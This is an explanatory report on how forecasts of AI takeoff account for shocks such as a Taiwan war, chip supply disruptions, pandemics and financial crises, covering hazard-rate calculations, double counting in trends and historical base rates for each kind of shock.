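# Wars, Supply Disruptions and Financial Crises in Forecasts of AI Takeoff

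## Smooth takeoff models and sudden shocks

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Forecasters study it with takeoff models, which are equations that project AI capability over time from computing power, research labor and investment. Most of these models produce smooth curves, but a war over Taiwan, a pandemic or a collapse in AI investment during the years they cover could change the number of chips and people working on AI within months. To include such events, forecasters have to estimate how likely they are, how much they would delay or hasten AI, and which countries and companies they would hit hardest.

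How long takeoff lasts, and how much a shock would lengthen it, depends on which milestones mark its start and end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, contrasts two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it ever doubles over one. A pandemic that kept companies from installing AI in factories but left laboratories running would lengthen takeoff by Christiano's definition, while its length by Bostrom's would stay about the same.

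Timelines are a separate matter because they concern when AI reaches a given level, and so when takeoff starts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, with an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord points out that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, a burst bubble may have taken out today's leading AI companies, and the world may have changed as much as it did over the past nine years, which brought a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. There is much more time for such events in the years before takeoff than during a takeoff that lasts one year.

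### How a takeoff model works

At the core of most takeoff models is a feedback loop: better AI does more AI research, which yields better AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the standard version from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, measured as the research work it does per unit of computing, and dA/dt is its rate of increase. L is research labor, and δ converts labor into progress. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number can yield less than twice the progress. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

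When AI does the research, labor comes from chips. If C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers, then L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. Researchers often express this balance as a single number, the returns to research effort, which is above 1 when progress accelerates. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that, at those values, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation if "no other bottlenecks emerged." A war or a chip shortage would be such a bottleneck.

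The product C × A is called effective compute. It is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a laboratory doubles its chips and its software improves to need only a third as much computing for the same result, effective compute grows sixfold. The measure is useful for thinking about shocks because it lets a forecaster compare a loss of chips with a number of months of software progress. However, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, notes that efficiency means the computing needed to reach an equal level of capability, so effective compute has no definite value until someone picks a measure of capability.

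The speed of progress in the equation depends only on A and C, not on dates or events, and the modeler either holds C fixed or lets it grow along a trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds both chips and human researchers fixed, arguing that chip supply is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over so short a time. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, let capital grow but add a cost for growing it fast, which smooths the path further. These assumptions are sensible for how fast the supply of chips can rise but worse for how fast it can fall, since a chip factory takes years to build and can stop in a day. Ord remarks in a footnote that A can only rise in this simple setup, and that a path which dips before climbing again requires progress to depend on time as well as on A. A shock makes progress depend on time in this way,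 because the chips disappear in a particular month, whatever level the software has reached.

Many forecasts give a wide range of outcomes, but the range usually doesn't account for surprises. It comes from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model many times and draws new values for the uncertain parameters each time. In Tadepalli's simulation, a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of draws, and doubt about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty over whether it occurs. Within each draw, the parameters stay fixed, the curve stays smooth, and there are no blockades. The 49 percent is therefore the chance of an acceleration in a world where chips and researchers remain constant, and the chance in the actual world could be lower or higher.

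### What counts as a shock

A shock is a sudden event, such as a war, supply halt, financial crash or pandemic, that changes the inputs to AI progress faster than the model's trends allow. Its speed distinguishes it from an ordinary slowdown. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecaster can account for even this large a slowdown by entering a lower growth rate.

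Electricity and training data work in much the same way. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Shortages like these build up over years and show up in the trend. The line between slowdowns and shocks is not perfectly sharp, since a power grid can cause either one, depending on whether it gradually runs out of spare capacity or loses its gas supply in a week.

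Sarma and colleagues point out that extrapolating a trend assumes continuity and cannot predict breaks. They are thinking of technical breakthroughs and plateaus, but the point seems even stronger for wars and pandemics, whose causes mostly lie outside the AI data.

A deliberate pause in AI development can be just as sudden, but it should be calculated separately. Governments or companies would choose to pause because of AI and could resume when they liked, and the history of wars and crashes doesn't show how often they would do so. The AI Futures Project now excludes such pauses by making its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Decisions that governments make for other reasons do count as part of a shock, such as when a state at war takes over AI companies' data centers for its army.

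### The channels

A shock can affect AI progress through five channels: new chips, installed chips, money, researchers and government decisions. Most real shocks would act through several at once.

When chip production or shipping stops, C stops growing, but the chips already in data centers keep running. Damage to installed chips, however, reduces C immediately. Missiles, sabotage or a long power cut could take a working data center offline in a day.

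Financial shocks affect AI development more slowly, because companies order chips and buildings well ahead. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Past that point, the companies as a group need to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares to keep building at the same rate, so trouble in credit or stock markets can slow data center construction even if nothing has gone wrong with AI itself.

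Illness, conscription and closed borders can all take researchers away from their work. Such losses probably slow AI research less than they used to, because AI is doing more of the work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This shift also makes research more vulnerable to a loss of the chips that AI runs on. But human researchers may still matter more than their share of the work suggests. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks complement one another, so the tasks that only humans can do limit how much the others contribute.

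Governments can respond to a shock with export bans, requisitions, subsidies or crash programs. Such responses are the clearest way a war might speed up AI development. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers what would happen if American or Chinese leaders recognized the importance of advanced AI during a conflict. It lists secret Manhattan Projects among the likely results, but also attacks on chip factories and data centers, which would slow it down.

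### Probabilities over several years

A takeoff forecast runs over years, so it needs the probability of a shock over the whole period. The usual starting point is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a shock happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant, the probability of at least one shock is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × years)

*Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA note by Adams (2017), uses the example of a 100-year flood. One flood per hundred years is a rate of 0.01 a year, which gives a 9.5 percent chance of a flood in any ten years, slightly below the 10 percent from multiplying the rate by ten. For a war with a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, the same formula gives 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 percent over ten years. Multiplication gives 20 percent because it yields the expected number of wars, and some decades would have more than one.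 The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a fixed time. At 2 percent a year, the chance is 82 percent for no war in a decade, 16 percent for exactly one, and a little under 2 percent for two or more.

At this rate, there is a 2 percent chance of this war starting during a one-year takeoff. If takeoff starts in 2038, Ord's median date, the chance of the war starting in the roughly twelve years before it is 21 percent. Most of the risk therefore falls before takeoff begins, unless AI progress itself provokes the war.

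Rates for unrelated shocks add up. Three shocks with hypothetical rates of 1, 2 and 5 percent a year have a combined rate of 8 percent a year, which gives a 55 percent chance that at least one arrives within ten years. A forecaster who dismisses each of them as unlikely will miss this. Adding the rates no longer works if one shock makes another more likely, as when a war sets off a financial crash.

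Published forecasts often give the probability for a period but not the rate. The annual rate is then −ln(1 − P) divided by the number of years, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a 30 percent chance over five years corresponds to about 7 percent a year. A constant rate is a strong assumption for something like a war, where tension rises and falls. NIST's *Exponential*, a page from the US standards agency's engineering handbook, suggests splitting the period into short stretches, each with its own constant rate. For example, a rate of 1 percent a year for five years and 4 percent for the next five adds up to 0.25, so the probability over the ten years is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22 percent.

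### Level loss and growth loss

The effect of a shock depends heavily on whether it causes a level loss, which sets progress back once before growth resumes at the old rate, or a growth loss, which lowers the rate itself for good. For example, if effective compute doubles every year, a shock that destroys half of it causes a level loss, while one that permanently stretches the doubling time to a year and a half causes a growth loss.

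| Doublings needed to reach the milestone | No shock | Level loss (half destroyed) | Growth loss (slower doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 6 | 6 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 11 years | 15 years |

Either loss delays a milestone two doublings away by one year. For a milestone ten doublings away, the level loss still causes a one-year delay, but the growth loss causes a five-year delay. It may be hard to tell soon after a shock which kind of loss has happened, and estimates made in advance also differ on this. The Taiwan essay cites a report estimating that other chipmakers would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, and a discussion predicting about 15 years of microprocessor production at the level of the early 2000s. A 20-month gap followed by a return to the old growth rate would be roughly a level loss.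 Fifteen years of depressed output would act as a growth loss for any milestone likely to fall within that period.

A drop in the level of one quantity can also slow the growth of another. In Ord's equation, halving C multiplies the speed of software progress by 0.5^λ. If λ is 0.5, an illustrative value, progress continues at 71 percent of its former speed until someone replaces the chips. Without replacements, a software milestone that was ten months away would be about fourteen months away, and one that was five years away would be about seven years away.

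### From a baseline to a forecast with shocks

With these pieces, a forecaster can add shocks to an existing forecast in five steps.

1. Check the baseline forecast, the distribution of dates or durations that the model gives before anyone adds a shock. If its makers have already pushed their dates back to allow for a war, adding one again counts it twice.
2. Estimate the hazard rate of each shock and convert it into a probability for the relevant period, keeping the years before takeoff apart from takeoff itself.
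3. Estimate the effect through each channel, and turn it into a capability delay, meaning how much later a stated milestone arrives. The delay needs a range, and the range may include negative values where a shock could speed AI up.
4. Allow for feedback and for changes of leader. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive military lead from AI could lead rivals to take or threaten preemptive action, in which case the hazard rate rises as AI improves. And a shock that costs the leading country two years and its rival six months may change who gets there first while hardly moving the date at which somebody does.
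5. Combine the results by simulation. Each run draws a smooth path from the baseline, draws whether and when shocks arrive, and applies the delay only if the shock comes before the milestone. (The formal version is a jump process, a random process that follows a smooth path except for sudden changes at random times.) If a war has an 18 percent chance of arriving in time and would cost two years, the average delay is only about four months. Most runs contain no war and keep their original dates, and the rest move back by the full two years.

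## Finding out which disruptions a forecast already includes

A baseline forecast may already include a disruption through its projections for chips and money, the random variation between runs, the authors' manual adjustments, or the historical data behind a trend. Manual adjustments and historical data are the easiest to miss because neither appears in the equations.

### Where the chips and money come from

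Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, though later models borrowed much from it. Davidson measured takeoff from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it, and estimated that it would end around 2040. In the model, spending on AI grows at one rate until AI can do about 6 percent of tasks, when investors "wake up" and spending grows faster. The model therefore includes a sudden speedup in investment but no event in which investors lose faith.

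In Epoch AI's *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so as to get the most value from consumption over time. The stock of computing hardware, Q, changes according to

dQ/dt = I × H − d × Q

where I is investment in chips after the cost of expanding quickly, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and d is the rate at which chips wear out or become obsolete. This is the natural place to add a war. A forecaster could set I to zero for two years, or remove a third of Q in a single month. The published model does neither.

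Adding the war this way would also understate the damage it would do if it came as a surprise, because the planner in the basic version has perfect foresight and would stock up on chips beforehand.

*GATE* has an optional setting for uncertainty about how much computing it takes to automate a given share of work. The planner in the model learns the amount gradually and invests more cautiously in the meantime. The setting adds no uncertainty about the supply of chips. A credit crisis would be even harder to represent than a disruption to that supply, because the model has no interest rates or prices for it to affect. The paper's long discussion of limitations covers data shortages, labor markets, competition between AI companies and regulation, but not wars, financial crises or pandemics.

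The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses projections of the leading AI company's computing power and staff. Both grow more slowly over time because of limits on chip production, investment, recruiting and energy, but neither drops suddenly.

In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to estimate the effect of policies that would reduce the computing power available for AI development. This could be very useful for studying shocks, since the same equations can be used whether chips are lost to regulation or to a blockade.

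Ord's and Tadepalli's 2026 models also leave out disruptions to computing supply, since both hold computing constant. Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those used to train new models or run experiments. If a shortage forced a company to cancel half its experiments to keep its AI researchers running, nothing in this model would change.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe, projects growth in AI computing slowing from 3.4-fold a year historically to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Capacity still rises from about 30 gigawatts to 370 without ever falling. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projects steady growth of 2.25-fold a year through 2027, based on better chips and more of them.

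Some forecasts use a company's own plans. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's projections of its spending to estimate the effect of slower growth in computing. Such a plan presumably assumes that the company can raise the money and get the chips, so it includes even less disruption than a historical trend, which averages over past disruptions.

### Random noise without jumps

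David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) might seem to be an exception, because randomness enters at every moment. Roodman modeled the whole world economy, using estimates of output going back to 10,000 BCE. The general form is

dY = g(Y) dt + s(Y) dW

where Y is world output, g is its expected growth, s is the size of the random disturbances, and dW is continuous random noise of the kind that physicists use to describe a particle jostled by molecules. Each simulated history takes a different wobbly path, and the median one runs off to infinity around 2047.

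This noise can't produce a shock, however, because its typical size grows with the square root of time and is therefore very small over short periods. Suppose output varies by about 3 percent a year around its expected path. Over one month, the typical variation is 3 percent divided by the square root of 12, or about 0.9 percent. A 10 percent fall within a month would be more than eleven times that, which in practice never happens. A jump process with a hazard rate of 2 percent a year would produce such a fall once every fifty years on average.

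Roodman's model includes past disasters indirectly. It is fitted to a historical record that contains plagues and world wars, which makes its noise larger than it would be for a more peaceful history. Adding a pandemic to the model would therefore partly count pandemics twice, even though no simulated path contains a recognizable pandemic.

### Adjustments made by hand

Forecasters often change a model's output to allow for things the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project is unusually open about this and publishes each author's adjustments next to the model's results. The project's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it.

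In December 2025, the model gave Eli Lifland, one of the authors, a median date of late 2030 for this milestone. He moved it to mid 2032. The AI Futures Project gives unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data as the main reasons. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model and was later glad he had. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. A two-year delay from a war couldn't explain a change of that size, although a lasting loss of growth might. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides, leaving a 6 percent chance of no artificial general intelligence by 2050.

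The AI Futures Project's supplement, which lists further adjustments, implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, which suggested that the forecasters might have had a war in mind. In mid 2026 the project acknowledged that this was misleading, because the authors "hadn't thought much about this" and some had assumed the opposite. The project has since corrected the supplement. According to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the adjusted forecasts didn't mention a possible conflict either. It seems that no one deliberately included a war, though a general allowance for error could still cover part of the risk.

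Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his own median had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. The reasons were all about AI rather than wars, supply disruptions or financial crises: better results from new models, and faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete.

In the mid-2026 update, Brendan Halstead, a third author, thought the model's 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 percent. His reasons include "unknown unknowns," which could mean almost anything. If shocks accounted for the whole change, about one in seven of the runs that reach the milestone by January 2030 would have to miss that date. Over the roughly three and a half years after the update, that would require a hazard rate of at least 4 or 5 percent a year, even if every shock caused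 a long enough delay. The adjustment is therefore large enough to include a serious risk of war, even if no one deliberately put it there.

Lifland thought unknown errors would probably slow takeoff itself too, but he gave more weight to reasons for a faster one, such as AI automating chip design and production. In December he raised from 43 to 60 percent his estimate of the chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an Automated Coder. For someone adding shocks to his forecast, double counting is mostly a risk in the years before takeoff, where his net adjustment goes in the same direction as a shock.

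### Whether to leave shocks out

The Taiwan essay accepts that it's "perfectly reasonable" to build a model without outside shocks, but argues that forecasters should say clearly when they have done so, and should estimate the chance of such events if it's significant. It argues that most AI forecasts assume any conflict with China would largely be about AI. This simplification was sensible when many people expected takeoff around 2027, because that left little time for an unrelated war. It became harder to defend once some of the same forecasters had median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s.

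The omission matters more when the forecast date is further away, and forecasters keep revising their dates. Suppose a war has a 2 percent chance of starting each year. In December 2025, when Lifland's median was mid-2032, the chance of the war starting before then was about 12 percent. By April 2026 he had moved his median to mid-2030, and the chance had fallen to about 8 percent. The omission matters less after that revision, but 8 percent is still too high to leave unmentioned.

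There are also good reasons to leave shocks out of a forecast. The AI Futures Project considers it more informative to forecast progress at the fastest technically feasible pace than to guess at the likelihood of various slowdowns. Such a forecast is easier to check against events, since a wrong date can't be blamed on a predicted war that never happened. It also lets readers add their own estimate of the risk, or one from people who study war, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of subjects such as Chinese military planning.

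Leaving shocks out of a forecast seems fine as long as the label is clear, but "as fast as is technically feasible" is only fairly clear. It excludes deliberate pauses, but a missile strike on a chip factory is harder to classify because it is a political act that physically limits computing. The label most naturally means that the forecasts exclude such strikes too, so a user would need to account for them separately.

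### Scenarios with wars in them

Wars are more common in scenarios, which describe one possible future in detail, than in models. The AI 2027 team runs tabletop exercises in which players act as companies and governments, starting from the scenario's situation in April 2027. The team reports that "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded" and that a few games end in a third world war. These games can help show how a conflict could unfold, but the share of games with an invasion isn't a probability, because every game starts in the middle of an intense AI race and players don't face the real consequences of losing.

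Written scenarios have a similar bias. In the main AI 2027 story, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because of America's lead in computing. In another scenario, discussed in the Taiwan essay, China does not blockade the island until 2034, in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI projects. These shocks are endogenous, meaning that their hazard rate depends on AI progress. A forecaster who estimated the risk of war from such stories would miss wars that start for older reasons, such as a dispute over Taiwan's status.

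The European think tank CFG takes a broader approach in its scenario work, using a RAND study as a template for testing paths of AI development against outside shocks. Numerical estimates are rarer, but in 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders published probabilities that wars, pandemics and other events would derail AI.

### Double counting

A trend fitted to historical data includes the average effect of whatever happened in those years. Suppose that AI computing doubles every year in quiet times, and that one crisis in the past ten years set growth back by six months. Computing then doubled 9.5 times in ten years, or 0.95 times a year. At this rate, a milestone ten doublings away will take about 10.5 years, which already allows for roughly one such crisis. A forecaster who adds another crisis per decade will get about 11 years and count the same risk twice.

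There are two ways to avoid this. The first is to remove the crisis from the data, use the quiet rate of one doubling a year, and then add future crises explicitly. The second is to keep the trend as it is and add only shocks that are larger than those in the data or of a different kind. The first shows the range of outcomes better, because the second uses a slightly lower growth rate, which spreads the damage evenly over every year and every run. In reality, crises would be unevenly spread, with none in some decades and two in others.

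The shocks a trend includes depend on the dates of its data. A trend fitted to data through 2020 includes at least the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and one that runs through 2026 includes that year's Iran war. A trend that starts in 2024 misses the worst of the pandemic. The effects of these shocks on AI may have been small, or even positive in places, and adjusting a forecast for a shock that had no effect on the data would not count its effect twice. The dates can also differ within a single forecast. The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update uses computing projections from December 2025, before the Iran war, and an April 2026 survey about coding speed.

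Trends in AI data don't include the effects of a war over Taiwan, because there hasn't been one. Adding those effects to an extrapolated trend would therefore double count them only if the forecasters had already adjusted for them by hand.

A small chance of very late dates may look like an allowance for disasters even when it has other causes. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog attributes the long right-hand tail to the shape of the distribution and to slower growth in computing and staff further out. Slower growth can make the tail very long even if the forecast includes no wars, because the same error then shifts the date further. If computing doubles every year, an error of one doubling in the computing required shifts the date by one year, but if it doubles only every three years, the same error shifts the date by three.

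When authors don't explain an adjustment, the best test is to ask whether they would change the forecast if they knew there would be no war, crash or pandemic. If they wouldn't, the adjustment doesn't cover shocks. If nobody can ask them, a forecaster can make two estimates, adding the shocks to the model's raw output in one and to the adjusted forecast in the other. For Lifland's December forecast, the starting points would be late 2030 and mid 2032. The gap between the two results shows how much the unexplained adjustment matters.

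### Questions to ask of any forecast

1. Does the date depend on a condition, such as no government slowdown, and would a war break that condition?
2. Do the figures for future chips and spending come from a past trend, a company's plans or an estimate of what factories can produce?
3. Can computing power or investment fall in any run, or only grow more slowly?
4. What changes between runs: the model's parameters, small continuous noise or actual events?
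5. Which years do the data cover, and did any shock in those years leave a visible mark?
6. Have the authors moved the dates by hand, and would they move them back if they knew that no shock was coming?
7. If the forecast includes a war, can it start for reasons unrelated to AI?

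## How often wars, pandemics and financial crises happen

A forecaster whose baseline contains no shocks needs a hazard rate for each kind of shock. Forecasters usually estimate this rate by counting past events and dividing by the number of years. The result depends heavily on which events are counted, because "war" can mean a conflict with 1,000 deaths or one with ten million, and "financial crisis" can mean bank failures in one country or a worldwide crash.

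### Wars

Most statistical work on war uses the Correlates of War project's list of interstate wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Nautilus notes that the list excludes civil wars and that civilian deaths don't count toward the threshold. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analyzed the 95 wars on the list that began between 1823 and 2003. A new war started every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between starts looked like those of a Poisson process with a constant rate.

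Most of these wars were too small to matter for AI. Clauset calls a war large if it is in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 24 such wars in 181 years, or about one every 7.5 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one somewhere in the world over ten years is 73 percent.

War sizes follow a power law, meaning that above about 7,000 deaths, each tenfold increase in the minimum death toll makes wars only about 3.4 times as rare. Very large wars are therefore much more likely than they would be if sizes clustered around an average, as human heights do. Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which works out to roughly 0.6 percent a year and 6 percent over ten years.

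War between great powers needs a separate count. From 1946 through 2026, the clearest case is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. One war in 81 years is a rate of 1.2 percent a year, or a 12 percent chance over ten years. A rate estimated from a single event is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the count, runs from 0.03 to 7 percent a year, which puts the ten-year probability between under 1 percent and about 50 percent. Some people would exclude Korea because China was not yet a great power. Without it, the count is zero, but the rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent a year (with no events in N years, the upper limit is about 3 divided by N).

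### Whether war has declined

Only five of the 24 large wars began after 1939, although those years make up more than a third of the record. Large wars began at a rate of 16 percent a year before 1940 and 8 percent a year afterwards, so a forecaster has to decide whether this "long peace" happened because the world became safer or because of good luck.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that war has declined, relying heavily on deaths as a share of population. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller disagreed in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no long-run decline in how often states start conflicts or in how deadly their wars become, apart from a drop in new conflicts after the Cold War.

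Clauset used simulations to test whether the long peace could have arisen by chance. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began but drew each war's size at random from the historical record, so wars had no tendency to become smaller over time. In 62 percent of the simulated histories, some stretch was at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. This test is fairly lenient, because the peaceful stretch could come at any point in the 181 years. A stricter test looks only at the 64 years after 1939. At the average rate for the whole record, about 8.5 large wars would be expected in that period, and the chance of five or fewer is about 15 percent. This is only weak evidence that large wars became less frequent. Clauset estimates that the pattern would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant.

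A test this weak also can't show that the rate stayed constant. Clauset accepts that the causes of war may have changed, but not dramatically. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used methods designed to detect sudden changes in this kind of data and found them in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. By contrast, *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) uses a different list of wars, covering 1816 to 2007, and finds no evidence that their unadjusted sizes declined.

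Much of the dispute is over whether to divide deaths by population. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars stay the same. Deaths per person are a sensible measure of someone's risk of dying in a war, but the number of wars seems more relevant to a takeoff forecast, because a blockade of a chip factory does the same damage however many people are alive.

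A reasonable approach is to try both rates, 8 and 13 percent a year, and see whether the forecast changes much. It probably won't for large wars in general, since many would be far from the factories and data centers that AI depends on.

### Pandemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected records of epidemics since 1600. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease into one and measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year divided by the world's population. They estimated the distribution of intensity from the 395 epidemics that ended by 1945, because vaccines and modern treatments cut many later ones short. They then combined this distribution with the number of epidemics that began between 2000 and 2019.

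The most intense epidemics also follow a power law, in which an epidemic ten times as intense as another is about five times as rare. The researchers estimate that an epidemic as intense as the influenza of 1918 to 1920 now occurs once every 400 years on average (95 percent interval: 332 to 489 years). The chance of such an epidemic is therefore 0.25 percent in one year, 1.2 percent in five years and 2.5 percent in ten.

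Epidemics as intense as Covid-19 occur every 59 years on average, which implies a probability of 1.7 percent in one year, 8 percent in five and 16 percent in ten. However, this estimate compares Covid-19, which governments fought with lockdowns and quarantines, with older epidemics that mostly ran their course. Marani and colleagues cite modeling in which up to eight times as many people would have died in some countries without such measures. At eight times the intensity, the average interval is 209 years and the ten-year probability falls to about 5 percent. This lower figure is arguably more relevant because it estimates how often a disease as dangerous as Covid-19 appears, and the border and office closures that such a disease can prompt affect AI development more directly than the number of deaths does.

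Some evidence also supports a higher estimate. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the record, and Marani and colleagues consider it plausible that environmental change will triple the current rate at which new diseases emerge. A tripled rate would raise the ten-year chance of an epidemic with Covid-19's intensity from 16 to about 40 percent. In 2021 Metabiota, a company that simulates outbreaks, put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 at 2.5 to 3.3 percent a year, or roughly 22 to 28 percent over ten years.

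The intervals that Marani and colleagues give, such as 55 to 64 years for Covid-19's intensity, are much too narrow to represent a forecast's full uncertainty. The intervals allow for errors of up to 50 percent in the historical records, but the choice between the 59-year and 209-year estimates matters far more.

### Financial crises

Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia's database for the International Monetary Fund lists 151 systemic banking crises around the world from 1970 to 2017, or about three a year. A forecaster usually needs the rate for one country, though. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022), in *Predictable Financial Crises*, compare three lists for a sample of 42 countries since 1950:

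- Baron, Verner and Xiong count a crisis if bank stocks fall by more than 30 percent and banks fail widely, or if there is a banking panic. Their rate is 4.0 percent per country per year.
- Reinhart and Rogoff rely on written accounts of bank runs, failures and bailouts, and their rate is 3.6 percent.
- Jordà, Schularick and Taylor combine several such histories and consult experts on each country. Their full list covers 17 countries since 1870, and their rate in this sample is 2.6 percent.

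The first of these lists has about 51 crises in 1,281 country-years (one country observed for one year). To turn this into a ten-year probability with an interval:

1. Divide 51 by 1,281 to get a rate of 0.040 a year.
2. Find the 95 percent interval for a Poisson count of 51, which is 38 to 67. Dividing by 1,281 gives rates of 0.030 to 0.052.
3. Convert each rate with 1 − exp(−rate × 10). The result is 33 percent, with an interval of 26 to 41 percent.

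The definition of a crisis can change this result more than the interval suggests. If any fall of more than 30 percent in bank stocks counts, the rate is 8.5 percent a year and the ten-year probability is 57 percent. If only panics count, the ten-year probability is 26 percent. Across all 42 countries, about 17 crises are expected in ten years, so at least one is nearly certain.

Forecasting takeoff requires estimating the chance of a crisis that cuts AI investment, which is harder than estimating the chance of a banking crisis. If half of American banking crises cut AI investment, the chance of such a crisis would be 2 percent a year, or 18 percent over ten years. But investment in a technology can also collapse without a banking crisis, as it did in the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002.

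Betting markets offer a more direct but rough estimate. On October 10, 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put a 6 percent chance on the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). With 82 days left in the year, that is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 28 percent a year, though the article treats it as a long shot. The annual rate is shaky because it is extrapolated from a small price with so little time left, and it depends heavily on what counts as bursting. Still, the example shows why probabilities should be converted to the same period before they are compared.

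### When credit and stock prices rise together

Greenwood and colleagues also show that the risk of a banking crisis varies a lot. They define a "red zone" for business lending, which a country enters when, over three years, business debt rises by at least about 9 percentage points relative to GDP and stock prices rise by at least about 30 percent after inflation. They define a similar zone for household debt and house prices.

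| Situation | Crisis within 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling growth in business debt and stock prices | 4.5% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Business red zone | 13.3% | 26.7% | 45.3% | 48.0% |
| Household red zone | 14.0% | 26.3% | 36.8% | 41.2% |

In the business red zone, the three-year risk works out to about 20 percent a year, five times the average rate. Most of the added risk comes in the second and third years, so a forecaster who looks only one year ahead will miss it. Debt growth alone is a much weaker signal. When business debt grew fast but stocks did poorly, the three-year risk was 19 percent.

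These figures come from only about 75 country-years in the business red zone, many of them consecutive years in the same boom. The warning also missed 36 percent of crises, which came without either red zone in the previous three years. Some of the missed crises spread from abroad. Germany, which had a crisis in 2008, was far from a red zone in 2007, but so many other countries were in one that a version of the model with global conditions put Germany's three-year risk at 37 percent.

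The United States easily meets the stock price condition. The S&P 500 stood above 7,800 in October 2026, up from about 4,300 three years earlier. The debt condition is harder to meet, because 9 percent of American GDP is nearly $3 trillion. The 45 percent figure would apply only if AI companies, alone or with other businesses, borrowed on that scale. Greenwood and colleagues found that red zones also predict falls in GDP. Even without a red zone, a fall in AI stocks could cut investment in data centers.

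### Clustering and changing rates

The crises of 2007 and 2008 hit many countries in the sample, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated crises would. If the 51 crises came in only 15 independent waves, the interval for the ten-year probability would widen from 26–41 percent to roughly 20–48 percent.

Clustering also changes the probability that a decade has any crisis. If a country has 0.4 crises per decade on average and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 33 percent. If they always come in pairs, there are 0.2 pairs per decade and the chance falls to 18 percent, but every decade with a crisis has at least two. Two crises in quick succession could be worse for AI than two far apart, because companies would face the second before recovering from the first.

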